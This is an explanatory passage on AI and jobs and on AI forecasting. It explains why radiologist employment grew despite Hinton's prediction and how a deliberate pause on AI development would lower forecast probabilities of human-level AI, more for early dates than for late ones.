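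Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong about jobs. Employment of radiologists has grown, and Narayanan says they have adopted AI enthusiastically. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

A study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talked to other doctors, supervised scans and taught. If AI did all the interpretation instantly, each radiologist could handle at most 56% more patients. Faster and cheaper scans also lead doctors to order more of them, which can use up the time saved.

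Radiologists kept their jobs because the software of the past ten years did one task, and only they could do their other work, such as talking, supervising and teaching. This is good evidence against predicting unemployment from a test score. It is much weaker evidence about how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would affect jobs, because HLMI by definition would do that other work too.

### Deliberate delay

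Most forecasts of AI capability, including the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates, assume that developers will go as fast as they can. That assumption became harder to defend in 2026 because developers paused some training over safety concerns, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Christiano called for a pause.

Laws have mostly restricted what people may use AI for. Illinois, for instance, has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025, though therapists may use it for paperwork. A rule like this delays only adoption, whereas a limit on training runs would also delay the development of more capable AI.

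A deliberate halt, like a loss of Taiwan's chips, would reduce the chance of human-level AI more for early dates than for late ones. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down, and adds 2 percentage points for each year after that, reaching 60% by the end of 2050. If governments stopped all progress for five years, starting now, her chance for 2030 would fall to zero, but her chance for 2050 would fall only to 50%. If she gave such a halt a 20% chance of happening, her overall forecast would be 16% for 2030 and 58% for 2050.
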